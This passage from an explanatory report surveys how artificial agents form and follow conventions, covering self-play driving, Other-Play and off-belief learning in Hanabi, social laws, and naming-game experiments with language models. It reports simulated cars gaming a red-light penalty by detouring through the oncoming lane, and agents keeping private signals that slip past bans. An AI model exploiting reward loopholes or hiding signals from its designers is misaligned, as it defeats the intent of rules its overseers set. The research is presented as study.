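A penalty for breaking a rule can also have loopholes. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a stop line on red, but each line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. Such detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected in another simulator. Most of the others arose because the two simulators defined a violation differently. These failures may not be inevitable, since Gigaflow, whose network was about ten times larger, had very few violations in the same tests, although its designers seem to have modelled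 traffic lights in much the same way.

Unfamiliar partners are a more general problem. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested self-play cars in 1,000 difficult traffic scenes. The cars caused almost no collisions when the cars around them ran a similar self-play program, but about ten times as many when the others followed a simple rule-based traffic model. This higher rate didn't steadily improve over 100 billion steps of training.

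The collision rates are better evidence than the overall scores that the self-play planner had adapted too closely to its training partners. The planner scored 60 out of 100 among self-play traffic and 47 among rule-based traffic. But a rule-based planner also scored higher among self-play traffic, with 29 compared with 24, so that traffic may be easier to drive in.

Gigaflow addresses this by varying how much weight each car's reward gives to comfort or collisions, so that cautious and aggressive drivers train together. Distelzweig and colleagues consider the method highly effective but expensive. It is less clear whether the method also removes arbitrary conventions, because all the cars still learn together in the same run.

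### The lever game

Hu and colleagues devised a game that isolates the problem. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both receive its points, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. The levers have no labels, so only their point values distinguish them.

A program trained in self-play settles on one of the nine 1-point levers and always scores 1 with its copy. Each run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, so separately trained programs match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Strangers would do much better with the 0.9 lever, because both can identify it, but self-play that maximises the team's score will never choose it.

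Hu and colleagues' alternative, Other-Play, trains an agent with a partner whose view of the game has been scrambled. The training objective is:

choose *π* to maximise E[*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂))]

Here *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the two players' strategies, and *J* is their expected score. *Φ* is the set of symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game's rules and payoffs unchanged. In each game, training draws one relabelling *φ* at random from *Φ* and applies it to the second player. E is the average over these draws.

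In the lever game, the relabellings shuffle the nine identical levers. An agent that always picks the same 1-point lever now has a partner who could be pulling any of the nine, so it averages 0.11. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, so choosing it scores 0.9.

Other-Play does much worse at the tunnel if its designer treats east and west as interchangeable, because the tunnel, unlike the lever game, has no good option that stays the same after relabelling. A program that learned "eastbound first" would meet a partner with the same rule half the time and one with the opposite rule the other half, averaging (3.5 − 9.5)/2 = −3 points. Other-Play would instead produce cars that go about 10% of the time from either end, for 1.24 points each, almost the same as the 1.23 they would get from choosing at random in the mixed equilibrium.

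### Other-Play in a card game

Hu and colleagues ran a harder test with the card game Hanabi. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own. Players use a limited number of hints to tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or number, and try to play cards in the right order. Swapping the colours doesn't change the game, so the researchers used those swaps as the symmetries. They also tried adding a training task in which agents learned to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

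| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play improved cross-play performance while barely reducing self-play performance. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, probably because it encouraged agents to rely on what they knew about the cards instead of on private signals.

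Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a good score in that kind of cross-play doesn't guarantee that an agent can work with people.

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and agents can still form private conventions if the list is incomplete. One Hanabi agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works however the colours are swapped. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, similarly found that relabelling the ingredients in a simulated kitchen didn't stop agents from forming habits based on fixed positions. When each agent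 saw the kitchen centred on itself, Other-Play averaged 117 points in cross-play, compared with 47 in an earlier study that used a different setup.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) proposes a method that doesn't need a list of symmetries. During training, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed base strategy, then learns the best way to continue from there.

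At level 1, the base strategy chooses moves at random. In the Cat and Dog game, a random Alice would turn on the light equally often for either animal, so Bob learns nothing from it. Removing the wall still helps, because Bob can then see the animal. Level-1 agents use only information that the rules guarantee. Two developers who start from the same base strategy should arrive at compatible agents, because their agents have no private signals to learn.

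At level 2, the agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. A level-1 player in Hanabi has some reason to give hints about cards that are ready to play. A level-2 player can learn this tendency and treat a hint as a sign that the card is playable, even if the hint reveals only its colour. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. The agents acquire conventions in a fixed sequence, so separate training runs are less likely to settle on different conventions.

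In Hanabi, the final agents in the sequence did about as well as Other-Play in self-play and significantly better in cross-play. When paired with a program that imitated human players, even the level-1 agent did better than earlier methods. As with Other-Play, developers need to agree on something in advance, here the base strategy and how many levels to train.

### Measuring how much agents rely on conventions

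A low cross-play score suggests that agents have incompatible conventions, but doesn't identify them. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, used a more direct measure in Hanabi called the convention gap. Whenever a player plays a card, a program calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. Averaged over many plays:

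convention gap = predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

For example, level-5 agents often played a card immediately after a hint about its colour. Read literally, the hints implied that 41.1% of these plays would fail, but only 0.8% did, a gap of 40.3 percentage points. The agents had evidently learned that a colour hint means "play this card". These plays made up 40.4% of all their plays and about three quarters of their total gap.

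Across all plays, the gap rose from 1.57 points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5. For people, it was 26.16 points in 425 games from an online platform whose players publish and teach a system of conventions. The difference was concentrated in a technique the players call a finesse, in which they hint at one card to prompt their partner to play another. In 193 such plays, people played a card that no hint had touched, with a literal failure rate of 69.6% and an actual rate of 5.7%. Level-5 agents rarely tried this. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express such a hint because it interprets each move through a fixed base strategy.

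A larger gap doesn't mean better play. Level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points, and the people averaged 18.52. A positive gap can also arise without any convention, if a partner tends to give hints about playable cards. The near-zero gap at level 1 suggests this effect is small, at least among those agents.

### What happens when a convention is blocked

Fukushima and Puphal then prevented level-5 agents from using certain conventions, without retraining them. When the agents couldn't play a card immediately after a colour hint, their score fell by 2.03 points, from 24.10 to 22.07. They often played the same cards a turn later, so the hint kept most of its meaning. When the researchers barred them from playing any card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points.

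The researchers also blocked the eight types of play that contributed most to the gap. Blocking each type alone lowered the score only slightly more than blocking random plays equally often. These eight losses added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight types together lowered the score by 1.84 points. The agents could work around the loss of one convention by using another, but they had fewer alternatives when several were blocked.

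A developer who finds a private signal between agents can't assume that banning it will stop them from passing the same information. The size of the loss after a ban is also a poor guide to how much the agents use the signal. Retraining could have reduced the losses further by giving the agents time to find better substitutes.

### Learning the conventions already in use

If a population already has a convention, a new agent can learn it instead of avoiding it. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, presents a method for this. The agent trains in self-play, with a copy of itself, but also receives examples of what members of the population did in particular situations. Training rewards it both for doing well with the copy and for matching the examples.

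A few examples can be enough to select a convention, because self-play then reinforces it. At the tunnel, chance determined whether self-play produced "eastbound first" or "westbound first". A handful of recordings in which westbound cars waited would push the westbound probability below the eastbound one, and self-play would then widen the gap. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes this as enlarging the convention's "basin of attraction", the range of starting points from which training reaches it.

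Driving researchers use related methods to keep cars trained by self-play close to human behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards a car for driving in ways that are likely under a model of human traffic. Other methods penalise departures from recorded human driving, but *TerraZero* (2026) notes that this keeps cars close to the recordings and limits what they can discover on their own.

These methods need examples from the population the agent will join. Recordings of human drivers may not help when two robotaxis meet, since people rarely face the same kind of standoff. Agents also can't learn a convention by observation if it doesn't exist yet.

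### Training with varied partners

Another approach prepares an agent for many possible conventions. The developer trains a range of partners, then trains the agent to work with all of them. But training the partners with different random seeds may not make them varied enough.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the partners' behaviour by penalising them for entering certain situations, such as a particular square on a grid, so that they had to find other ways to complete the task. In one game, four agents started together and had to reach four different destinations, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their copies but 77 with agents from other runs. A method that used partners from different seeds and stages of training raised the score with agents from other runs to 236.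 Kang and colleagues' agents scored 982 with their copies and 957 with agents from other runs.

Agents in this game can see one another's movements, so an agent can notice where another is heading and choose a different destination. That takes time, and a wrong first move doesn't cause a crash.

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, considered partners that can adapt too. An agent that always follows its partner may get stuck with a poor convention even though the partner could use a better one. Their method has three stages:

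1. Train agents in self-play and group them by which ones work well together. Each group represents one convention.
2. Train a second set of agents to adapt to some of these conventions, but not all of them.
3. Train the final agent with partners from both sets.

The final agent isn't told how flexible its partner is, so it learns to try a better convention first and switch to the partner's choice if the partner doesn't follow. In a 20-round matching game with a partner that could use only the worst convention, it tried better ones for three to six rounds before switching. Most other agents switched after one to three rounds.

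Sriraman and colleagues report that when conventions differed in value, their method gained 10–50% with adaptable partners and lost up to 5% with inflexible ones. The loss was sometimes larger. In one version of a simulated manufacturing task, the better form of their method scored 74 with inflexible partners, compared with 81 for the best alternative.

Probing suits agents that will work together for some time. But at the tunnel, a car that tries "I go first" to see whether the other car adapts could crash on its first attempt.

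### Coordinating through shared attention

Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE, lets agents coordinate during the encounter by showing each other what they are paying attention to, much as people follow each other's gaze to an object. MATE extends Other-Play by giving each agent a map of where its partner's neural network was focusing a moment earlier. It also rewards each agent during training for focusing on relevant objects that its partner will soon focus on too.

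The researchers tested MATE in a game where two agents must choose the same card out of five. They have seven steps to look and point before choosing privately. Training scrambles the cards' colours and positions differently for each agent, so neither can rely on "always red" or "always the left one". Self-play agents matched every time with their copies but only about 20% of the time with agents from other training runs, no better than chance. Other-Play agents stayed at chance in both cases, because Other-Play removed the arbitrary choices without providing another way to choose. MATE agents matched 87% of the time with their copies and 82% with agents from other runs.

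Removing any one of MATE's three components brought cross-play performance back to chance. Sharing attention did not help unless training also directed it at relevant objects, and without Other-Play the agents went back to private conventions. MATE also had the best cross-play results in a food-gathering game and in the simulated kitchen, where it scored 132 to Other-Play's 117.

MATE is closer to real-time negotiation than to a fixed rule, because the agents reach a choice through several rounds of signals. It still depends on a pre-agreed convention, since both agents must share their attention in a format they have both learned to use. The tests covered only agents trained with the same method, and most required a shared target, whereas cars at the tunnel need opposite roles. Benintendi and colleagues leave dividing up tasks to future work.

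### Removing arbitrary conventions or teaching one

Other-Play and level-1 off-belief learning spare developers from choosing between "eastbound first" and "westbound first". Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well agents can do without such a rule. In the lever game, they lose only 0.1 points out of 1. At the tunnel, they would average 1.24 points instead of 3.5, almost two thirds less.

These methods also work best if everyone uses them. Hu and colleagues proved that if one agent's designer uses Other-Play, the partner's designer can't do better than to use it too. But this doesn't apply when the partner already follows a convention. An Other-Play car that went 10% of the time would average about 1.04 points against cars that always followed "eastbound first", compared with 3.5 if it learned their rule.

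Teaching everyone one standard convention avoids that loss, and the Hanabi players show that strangers can learn a complicated one. Their convention gap was already 18.3 points in the opening turns, compared with 6.8 for level-5 agents. They didn't have to discover each other's signals during the game. But someone has to write the standard, persuade others to adopt it and revise it when it fails.

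Teaching agents a standard is the better choice for frequent right-of-way conflicts, because the agents need different roles and have little time to probe each other. Cautious play that relies only on guaranteed information is more useful as a fallback for situations the standard doesn't cover, or for partners that may not know it. Distelzweig and colleagues' hybrid planner offers some support for combining methods. It used a rule-based planner whenever that planner found an acceptable manoeuvre, and a self-play program otherwise. The hybrid outperformed either component alone in nearly every test, although its rules concerned safe driving in general, not right of way.

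Reinforcement learning can also teach a written rule. Capasso, Maramotti and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught simulated cars to give priority to traffic from the right. Each car saw vehicles with priority over it in black and those that had to yield to it in white. A car lost 1 point for a crash with a black vehicle and 0.5 for a crash with a white one. The cars learned to handle intersections, but the researchers left out cases where every approach had the same sign, so the cars never had to resolve the four-way deadlock in training.

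A rule can be harder to turn into a reward than to write. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalising cars that drive through an intersection on red, even if they avoid the stop line. They haven't found a general way to calculate whether a car yielded when it should have. For this, they suggest combining self-play with recordings of human drivers, who have already learned to yield.

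## How to choose a convention

A designer can compare possible rules and pick one before any agents meet, or a convention can emerge as agents adapt to one another over many encounters. For example, committees wrote the rules of the sea, while simulated cars learned to keep right through self-play. Designing a convention requires someone to work out the rule and persuade others to adopt it. An emergent convention requires neither, but agents fail to coordinate while it is forming, and the one they settle on may not be the best available.

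### Six criteria for a rule

Cannell (1981), in *Collision Avoidance as a Game of Co-ordination*, complained that debates about collision rules at sea set personal experience against very general mathematics, with no agreed criteria for judging either. Cannell called for a formal statement of what a successful rule must achieve and what practical difficulties it faces. The experience of ships, aircraft and cars suggests six criteria:

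- Both agents can work out the same roles from what they observe.
- Every encounter has exactly one answer, unlike the one between three ships with conflicting duties.
- Agents can apply the rule in the time they have.
- The rule is efficient, which means that it produces a high total payoff.
- It is fair over many encounters, so the same agent doesn't always have to wait.
- It tolerates errors, so a small misreading doesn't cause a disaster.

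A logically perfect rule can still fail in practice. In *Mathematics and the Collision Regulations*, part of a dispute between mathematicians and mariners, Wylie doubted that one mathematically flawless system would work "even on a planet composed solely of deep water" where mathematicians crewed every ship.

At the tunnel, it is possible to calculate how much error a rule can tolerate. Suppose each car has a probability *e* of misreading its role. If only the car that should wait gets it wrong, both go. If only the car that should go gets it wrong, both wait. If both get it wrong, they swap roles and pass safely. Each car's average payoff is then:

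3.5 − 26*e*(1 − *e*)

At a 1% error rate, the average is 3.24 points, and the rule beats choosing at random until the error rate reaches about 9.7%. If a crash has a payoff of −200 instead of −20, the average at a 1% error rate falls to 1.46 points, and the limit falls to about 1.2%.

When a car wrongly goes, each car loses an average of 23.5 points, compared with 2.5 when a car wrongly waits and causes a needless stalemate. A good rule therefore makes waiting the default for a car that is unsure of its role.

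### Four rules for the tunnel

The table scores four possible rules on these criteria. Under the last rule, a transmitter at the tunnel picks a car at random and sends both cars the result.

| Criterion | Lower serial number first | First to arrive | More urgent first | Coin flip by shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reading by both | Good | Poor if arrivals are close | Poor without a common scale | Good |
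| Exactly one answer | Good | Needs a tie-break | Needs a tie-break | Good |
| Quick to apply | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Efficient | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Fair over time | Poor | Good | Fair | Good |
| Tolerant of errors | Good | Poor if arrivals are close | Fair | Good if cars wait without a signal |

Comparing serial numbers always determines which car goes first, as long as the cars can exchange them and no two are the same. Software can detect most garbled messages and make the car wait. However, the rule is unfair to cars with high numbers. A car whose number is higher than 90% of the others averages 3.1 points, compared with 3.9 for a car whose number is lower than 90% of the others. Letting the lower number go first on even dates and the higher one on odd dates would largely fix this.

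Going in order of arrival needs no messages, and each car goes first about half the time. But when two cars arrive almost together, each might have a 50% chance of believing it was first. Both would then go in a quarter of these encounters, and the average payoff would be −3 points. If only 1% of encounters are this close, the overall average is still about 3.4, or 3.0 if a crash has a payoff of −200.

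Urgency is the only one of the four that takes the cars' needs into account. Suppose one car in ten carries a patient, so that going first is again worth 10 points to it. Cars average 4.07 points if patients go first and 3.80 under a rule that ignores them. In 82% of encounters, either both cars have a patient or neither does, so the rule needs a tie-break. The cars also need a common scale for comparing, say, a patient with a broken arm and a passenger about to miss a flight, and some cars may claim urgency falsely.

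A coin flip by shared signal works like a traffic light. It is fair, but the cars need another rule if the transmitter fails.

A designer can combine these rules by applying them in order. A car with a verified patient could go first, then a car that clearly arrived earlier, then the one with the lower serial number. The cars may disagree about whether they tied, as can happen at a four-way stop. If both must stop before they use the serial numbers, a disagreement delays them instead of risking a crash. For a simple tunnel, "eastbound first" may be the better tie-break because it needs no messages. Serial numbers are more useful in places like car parks, where direction may not distinguish the cars.

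### Social laws for machines

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) formalized the design of such rules in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. They had in mind buildings with perhaps 100 mobile robots, each with its own programmer. No single programmer could be expected to control all the robots, and robots that negotiated every conflict might have to negotiate at every step. A rule such as "keep right" prevents head-on collisions without central control or negotiation.

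In their theory, a social law is a set of restrictions on which actions agents may take in which situations. Within those limits, each programmer can plan as they like.

Shoham and Tennenholtz illustrated the idea with robots on a square grid. Under one law, every robot followed the same one-way loop through all the squares. This prevented collisions even if the robots couldn't see one another, but on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot could need nearly 10,000 steps to reach a square next to it.

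Another law used a network of one-way streets, with special rules for moving within each block. Robots crossed junctions in order of arrival, and those moving along columns went first in a tie. Robots had to be able to see others one square away. On a large grid with relatively few robots, a journey as long as the side of the grid would take at most about three times as long as it would for a robot alone.

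They also considered numbering the robots and letting them move in turn. With 50 robots, each would move only once every 50 time slots. Adding a robot could mean reprogramming the others. Numbers cause much less delay at the tunnel because the cars use their numbers only when they meet.

### Why good laws are hard to find

A stricter law makes other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer ways to reach its goal. Shoham and Tennenholtz called a law useful if every agent could get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents did within the law.

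Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. Roughly, this means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The restrictions are hard to choose because they interact. Suppose a robot can safely turn left only if the law bans right turns, but needs to turn right later in its route. Banning right turns makes the left turn safe but blocks the rest of the route. With 100 actions to allow or ban, there are about 10³⁰ possible laws.

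A designer has to find the law only once, before the agents meet, so a slow search may be acceptable. People can also see that "keep right" works without comparing it with every alternative. Shoham and Tennenholtz found that finding a law becomes much easier if each agent consists of a few separate components and only a few laws affect each one.

*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) proves that finding the least restrictive law is hard even when each agent acts only once. The law must ban at least one action from every combination that leads to a bad outcome. Approximation methods can find a reasonably small set of bans quickly. For encounters between two agents, a standard method bans at most twice as many actions as necessary.

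One of their examples also shows why the tunnel needs roles. In it, two players must avoid making the same choice, and the law has to treat them alike. At the tunnel, such a law would have to ban both going and waiting, leaving the cars with no legal action. A workable law has to distinguish between the cars, for instance by banning westbound cars from going and eastbound cars from waiting.

### Leaving room to negotiate

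Shi and Naumov also show how a law can leave room for negotiation. In their main example, three factories must each dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish die if all three choose the same day.

- Giving each factory its own day takes six bans, because each factory is banned on the other two days.
- Three bans are enough if factory A can't dump on day 1, B on day 2 or C on day 3.
- With only the bans on A and B, all three factories could still choose day 3. But C can prevent this by choosing another day, whatever the others do.

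Under the last law, C can try to negotiate for day 3 and choose another day if the talks fail. This is a precise version of negotiating with a convention as the fallback. C is also clearly responsible if everyone chooses day 3.

Shi and Naumov show that a single ban, on A dumping on day 1, still leaves someone responsible for any disaster. B and C could each save the fish by choosing day 1, but each might leave it to the other, which creates a new coordination problem. For urgent encounters, a second ban is worth adding to avoid this problem.

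Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, favour laws with few restrictions because agents can adapt more easily when their goals or abilities change. A less restrictive law can also allow more interference, however. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, propose a measure of this trade-off for settings where actions have uncertain results. *E* is what an agent could expect to earn under the law if the others followed a default behaviour, such as doing nothing. *α* is the share of *E* that the agent is sure to keep when everyone obeys the law but otherwise plans as if alone. The law then guarantees the agent:

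*α* × *E*

Suppose a speed limit of 10 miles an hour lets a car earn 50 points on an empty road (*E*) and keep 98% of them in traffic (*α*). The law then guarantees 49 points. Now suppose a limit of 30 miles an hour raises *E* to 100. The looser law is better if the car keeps 70% of its points in traffic, which guarantees 70, but worse if it keeps only 40%. *E* and *α* may differ between cars, so the measure doesn't determine which law is best for everyone.

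These calculations assume that every agent obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) warned that when agents have different designers, obeying some laws may be irrational. So a designer should also check whether an agent that expects the others to obey would gain by breaking the law.

### First come, first served in nature

Some animals follow conventions that nobody designed. According to *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit*, some butterflies, damselflies and social spiders retreat from a territory if another animal is already there, regardless of how strong that animal is. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) used game theory to explain how a difference between two animals can settle a contest even if it has little effect on who would win a fight or what the prize is worth. Their example was which animal found the resource first.

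Suppose two animals compete for a territory worth 4 points, and the loser of a fight loses 10. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning and averages −3 points. If only one will fight, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If neither will fight, each averages 2.

An animal that follows the "bourgeois" strategy fights if it is the owner and retreats if it is the intruder. If every animal does this and is owner and intruder equally often, each averages 2 points. Among such animals, one that always fought would average 0.5 and one that always retreated would average 1. Neither could spread, so the bourgeois strategy is evolutionarily stable.

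The opposite convention, in which intruders fight and owners retreat, also yields 2 points and is just as stable in this game. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* notes that it is almost nonexistent in nature. This may be because owners value their territory more than intruders do. Even a modest real difference between the roles might therefore determine which convention emerges.

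According to Parker and Rubenstein's *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, either convention lasts only if fighting is harmful enough. In the example, the loser must lose more than 4 points. Strong animals may also abandon the convention. In the simulations in *Avoiding the bullies*, large differences in power led the highest-ranked individuals to do so, and the convention eventually collapsed for everyone.

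Maynard Smith and Parker also predicted that animals would fight when they had imperfect information about their roles. Two animals that each believe they arrived first face the same problem as two cars that reach the tunnel at almost the same time.

### Why a worse convention can win

Agents may settle on a convention because it is safer, even when another is better for everyone. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and each can keep its speed or slow down. The payoffs come from a standard game that Bokrantz uses to explain the theory.

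| | Other robot keeps speed | Other robot slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot keeps speed** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Robot slows down** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

There are two equilibria: both robots keep their speed, or both slow down. They earn twice as much if both keep their speed. But a robot that doesn't know what the other will do, and gives each action a 50% chance, expects 2 points from keeping its speed and 2.5 from slowing down. Slowing down is therefore the risk-dominant convention. Keeping speed is the better choice only if the other robot is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

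Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed how this difference affects which convention lasts. In Young's model, different players play the game repeatedly. Each knows only part of the past play and chooses the best response to it, but occasionally makes a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, players typically follow one convention almost all the time in the long run. In two-player, two-action games like this one, that convention is the risk-dominant one.

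The number of mistakes needed to change the convention explains why. Suppose each robot bases its choice on ten past actions by other robots. If everyone has been keeping speed, four mistaken slowdowns in that sample make slowing down the better choice. Switching back from slowing down to keeping speed takes seven mistakes. If each mistake has a 1% chance, the probability of four specific mistakes is 1 in 100 million and that of seven is 1 in 100 trillion, which makes the better convention roughly a million times easier to disrupt.

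Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, found that continuing random changes greatly reduce the number of conventions that survive in the long run. This result can also hold when agents meet only their neighbours. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that the risk-dominant convention is favoured on any network if every mistake is equally likely.

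However, the long run may be too long to matter. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) notes that random errors can take an extremely long time to change a convention, and that different assumptions about mistakes can favour any stable convention. These assumptions are important for software because a faulty update could make thousands of robots slow down at once, whereas Young's calculation treats mistakes as independent.

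The theory gives no reason to choose "eastbound first" over "westbound first", because the two are equally good and equally risky. In the corridor, a designer who can get every robot to keep its speed doubles the robots' payoff. But if many unfamiliar robots use the corridor, slowing down may be the better choice.

### Language models that agree on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models could form a convention through repeated encounters. It used the naming game, in which agents are paired at random and each chooses a name. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Most groups had 24 copies of one model, choosing from ten single-letter names. Agents could see their last five encounters but weren't told that they belonged to a group.

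All four models tested reached a shared convention. Three did so by about round 15, and Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Agents settled on some letters more often than others, even when they had no preference at the start. In a test with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time before their first encounter, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third encounter, they chose it 56.3% of the time.

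This happened because the agents reacted differently to equivalent experiences. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M again 85% of the time. When the letters in its history were reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the resulting preference a collective bias, and a developer who tested only an agent's first choice would miss it.

The researchers then added committed agents that always used the other name. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% had been enough to overturn a convention. Among the language models, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was already in use. The 2% threshold was for Llama 3 in groups of 48, where one committed agent was enough. Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned the weaker name with no committed agents at all.

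These results suggest that agents can agree on a convention, but they give less support for letting one emerge during urgent encounters. With ten equally likely names, two newcomers match only 10% of the time. Agents could tolerate those early failures because the penalty for each was 50 points and they kept playing. The game also didn't require agents to take opposite roles.

### Whether the models already knew the game

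In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued that the agreement was less spontaneous than it seemed. They said the simulation's code narrowed agents' options to the last name that had produced a match, which made later matches more likely. They also suggested that the models had learned about such games from their training data and were reproducing the expected result.

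To test this, Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most recognised it as a coordination game and said that players should repeat a successful choice. Many, though fewer, also predicted that everyone would end up making the same choice.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defended the narrowing of options as a standard part of the naming game. They also asked models whether the description was of a game against one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. If agents had stuck with the first name that worked, different pairs would have settled on different names and the group would not have agreed.

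In the original experiment, Llama 3.1 agents that had matched on M and then failed when a partner chose Q switched to Q 84% of the time, which supports this argument. Repeating a successful name also doesn't explain why committed minorities could overturn a convention, according to the reply.

The criticism applies best to the word "spontaneous", because training may well have taught the models to repeat successes and respond to failures. It is less convincing as an explanation of which name won or how many agents it took to replace that name. For a designer predicting what a group of agents will do, where their habits came from matters less than whether those habits persist in unfamiliar situations.

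### Group size, memory and networks

Larger groups can settle on different conventions from smaller ones. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how four models responded to each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five past encounters in a two-word naming game. They could then simulate huge groups without querying the model each time.

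Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it and sometimes created a new preference. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to choose "gay". The four models had nearly identical initial preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents favoured "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his".

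Chance mattered less as groups grew. In one set of GPT-4o simulations, the share of groups that settled on the favoured word rose with group size, from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100%. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with 24 agents may therefore be a poor guide to how thousands will behave. A few large Llama groups never reached agreement.

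Agents that meet only certain partners may form several local conventions. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) reports 432 simulations with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each connected to three others. In the paper's "decentralized" networks, short paths linked all the agents. Its "centralized" networks had more tightly connected clusters or longer paths between agents. The table shows how many encounters a group took to settle into a stable pattern and how often pairs matched at the end.

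| Network | Encounters remembered | Encounters before settling | Final matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralized | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralized | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralized | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

Centralized groups with long memories settled fastest, but often on several conventions at once. Clusters agreed internally and then stopped changing. Agents that linked different clusters had the most trouble, because their partners used different names. Longer memories made this worse by preserving conflicting experiences.

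Robotaxis could face a similar problem if cars in different cities developed different habits. A high success rate within each city would therefore not show that the cities share one convention.

### What it costs to change a convention

Once a convention exists, replacing it can be hard even if everyone would prefer another. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters rejected switching to the right, but parliament approved the switch in 1963.

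Sweden switched the side of the road it drove on all at once. At 4:50 a.m. on 3 September 1967, drivers had to stop, move to the other side and wait until 5:00 before continuing. The authorities had spent years preparing road signs, junctions and buses, and they lowered speed limits for the transition. Accidents fell at first, probably because people drove more carefully, but later returned to their usual level.

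A gradual switch would have been disastrous, as the tunnel game shows. Suppose a fraction *x* of cars has changed from "eastbound first" to "westbound first". Cars with different rules either both go or both wait, so the average payoff is:

3.5 − 26*x*(1 − *x*)

The average payoff per encounter falls from 3.5 to 1.16 points when 10% of cars have switched to the new rule, and to −3 when half have. If cars switch at a steady rate, the average loss during the transition is 4.3 points per encounter. If the transition lasts for 1,000 encounters per car and the new rule is worth 0.1 points more per encounter than the old one, each car would need about 43,000 further encounters to recover the loss.

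Software makes it easier to switch every car at the same time, because developers can install both rules in advance. But if 1% of cars miss the update, the average is still only 3.24 points, or 1.46 if a crash has a payoff of −200.

A safer approach is to extend the old rule instead of reversing it. Cars could keep "eastbound first" but let an updated eastbound car give way when a westbound car reports a patient. The westbound car would go only after the eastbound car confirmed that it was yielding. If the eastbound car hadn't been updated, it would send no confirmation and go first as before. The patient would lose some time, but old and new cars could share the tunnel throughout the transition.

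## How to verify that agents follow a convention

Suppose two carmakers announce that their cars follow "eastbound first" at the tunnel. Before relying on this, a regulator has to check whether the rule prevents crashes when every car obeys it, whether each maker's cars obey it, and whether two cars that meet will agree on which of them is eastbound.

Cars can disagree about their roles even if the rule is safe and both makers have programmed it correctly. In a tunnel that runs almost due north, one car might be heading 1° and the other 181°. The car heading 1° is travelling very slightly east, so it has priority. But if the other car's compass is off by 2°, it might read 179°, which is also slightly east, and both cars will go.

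### Turning a sentence of law into a formula

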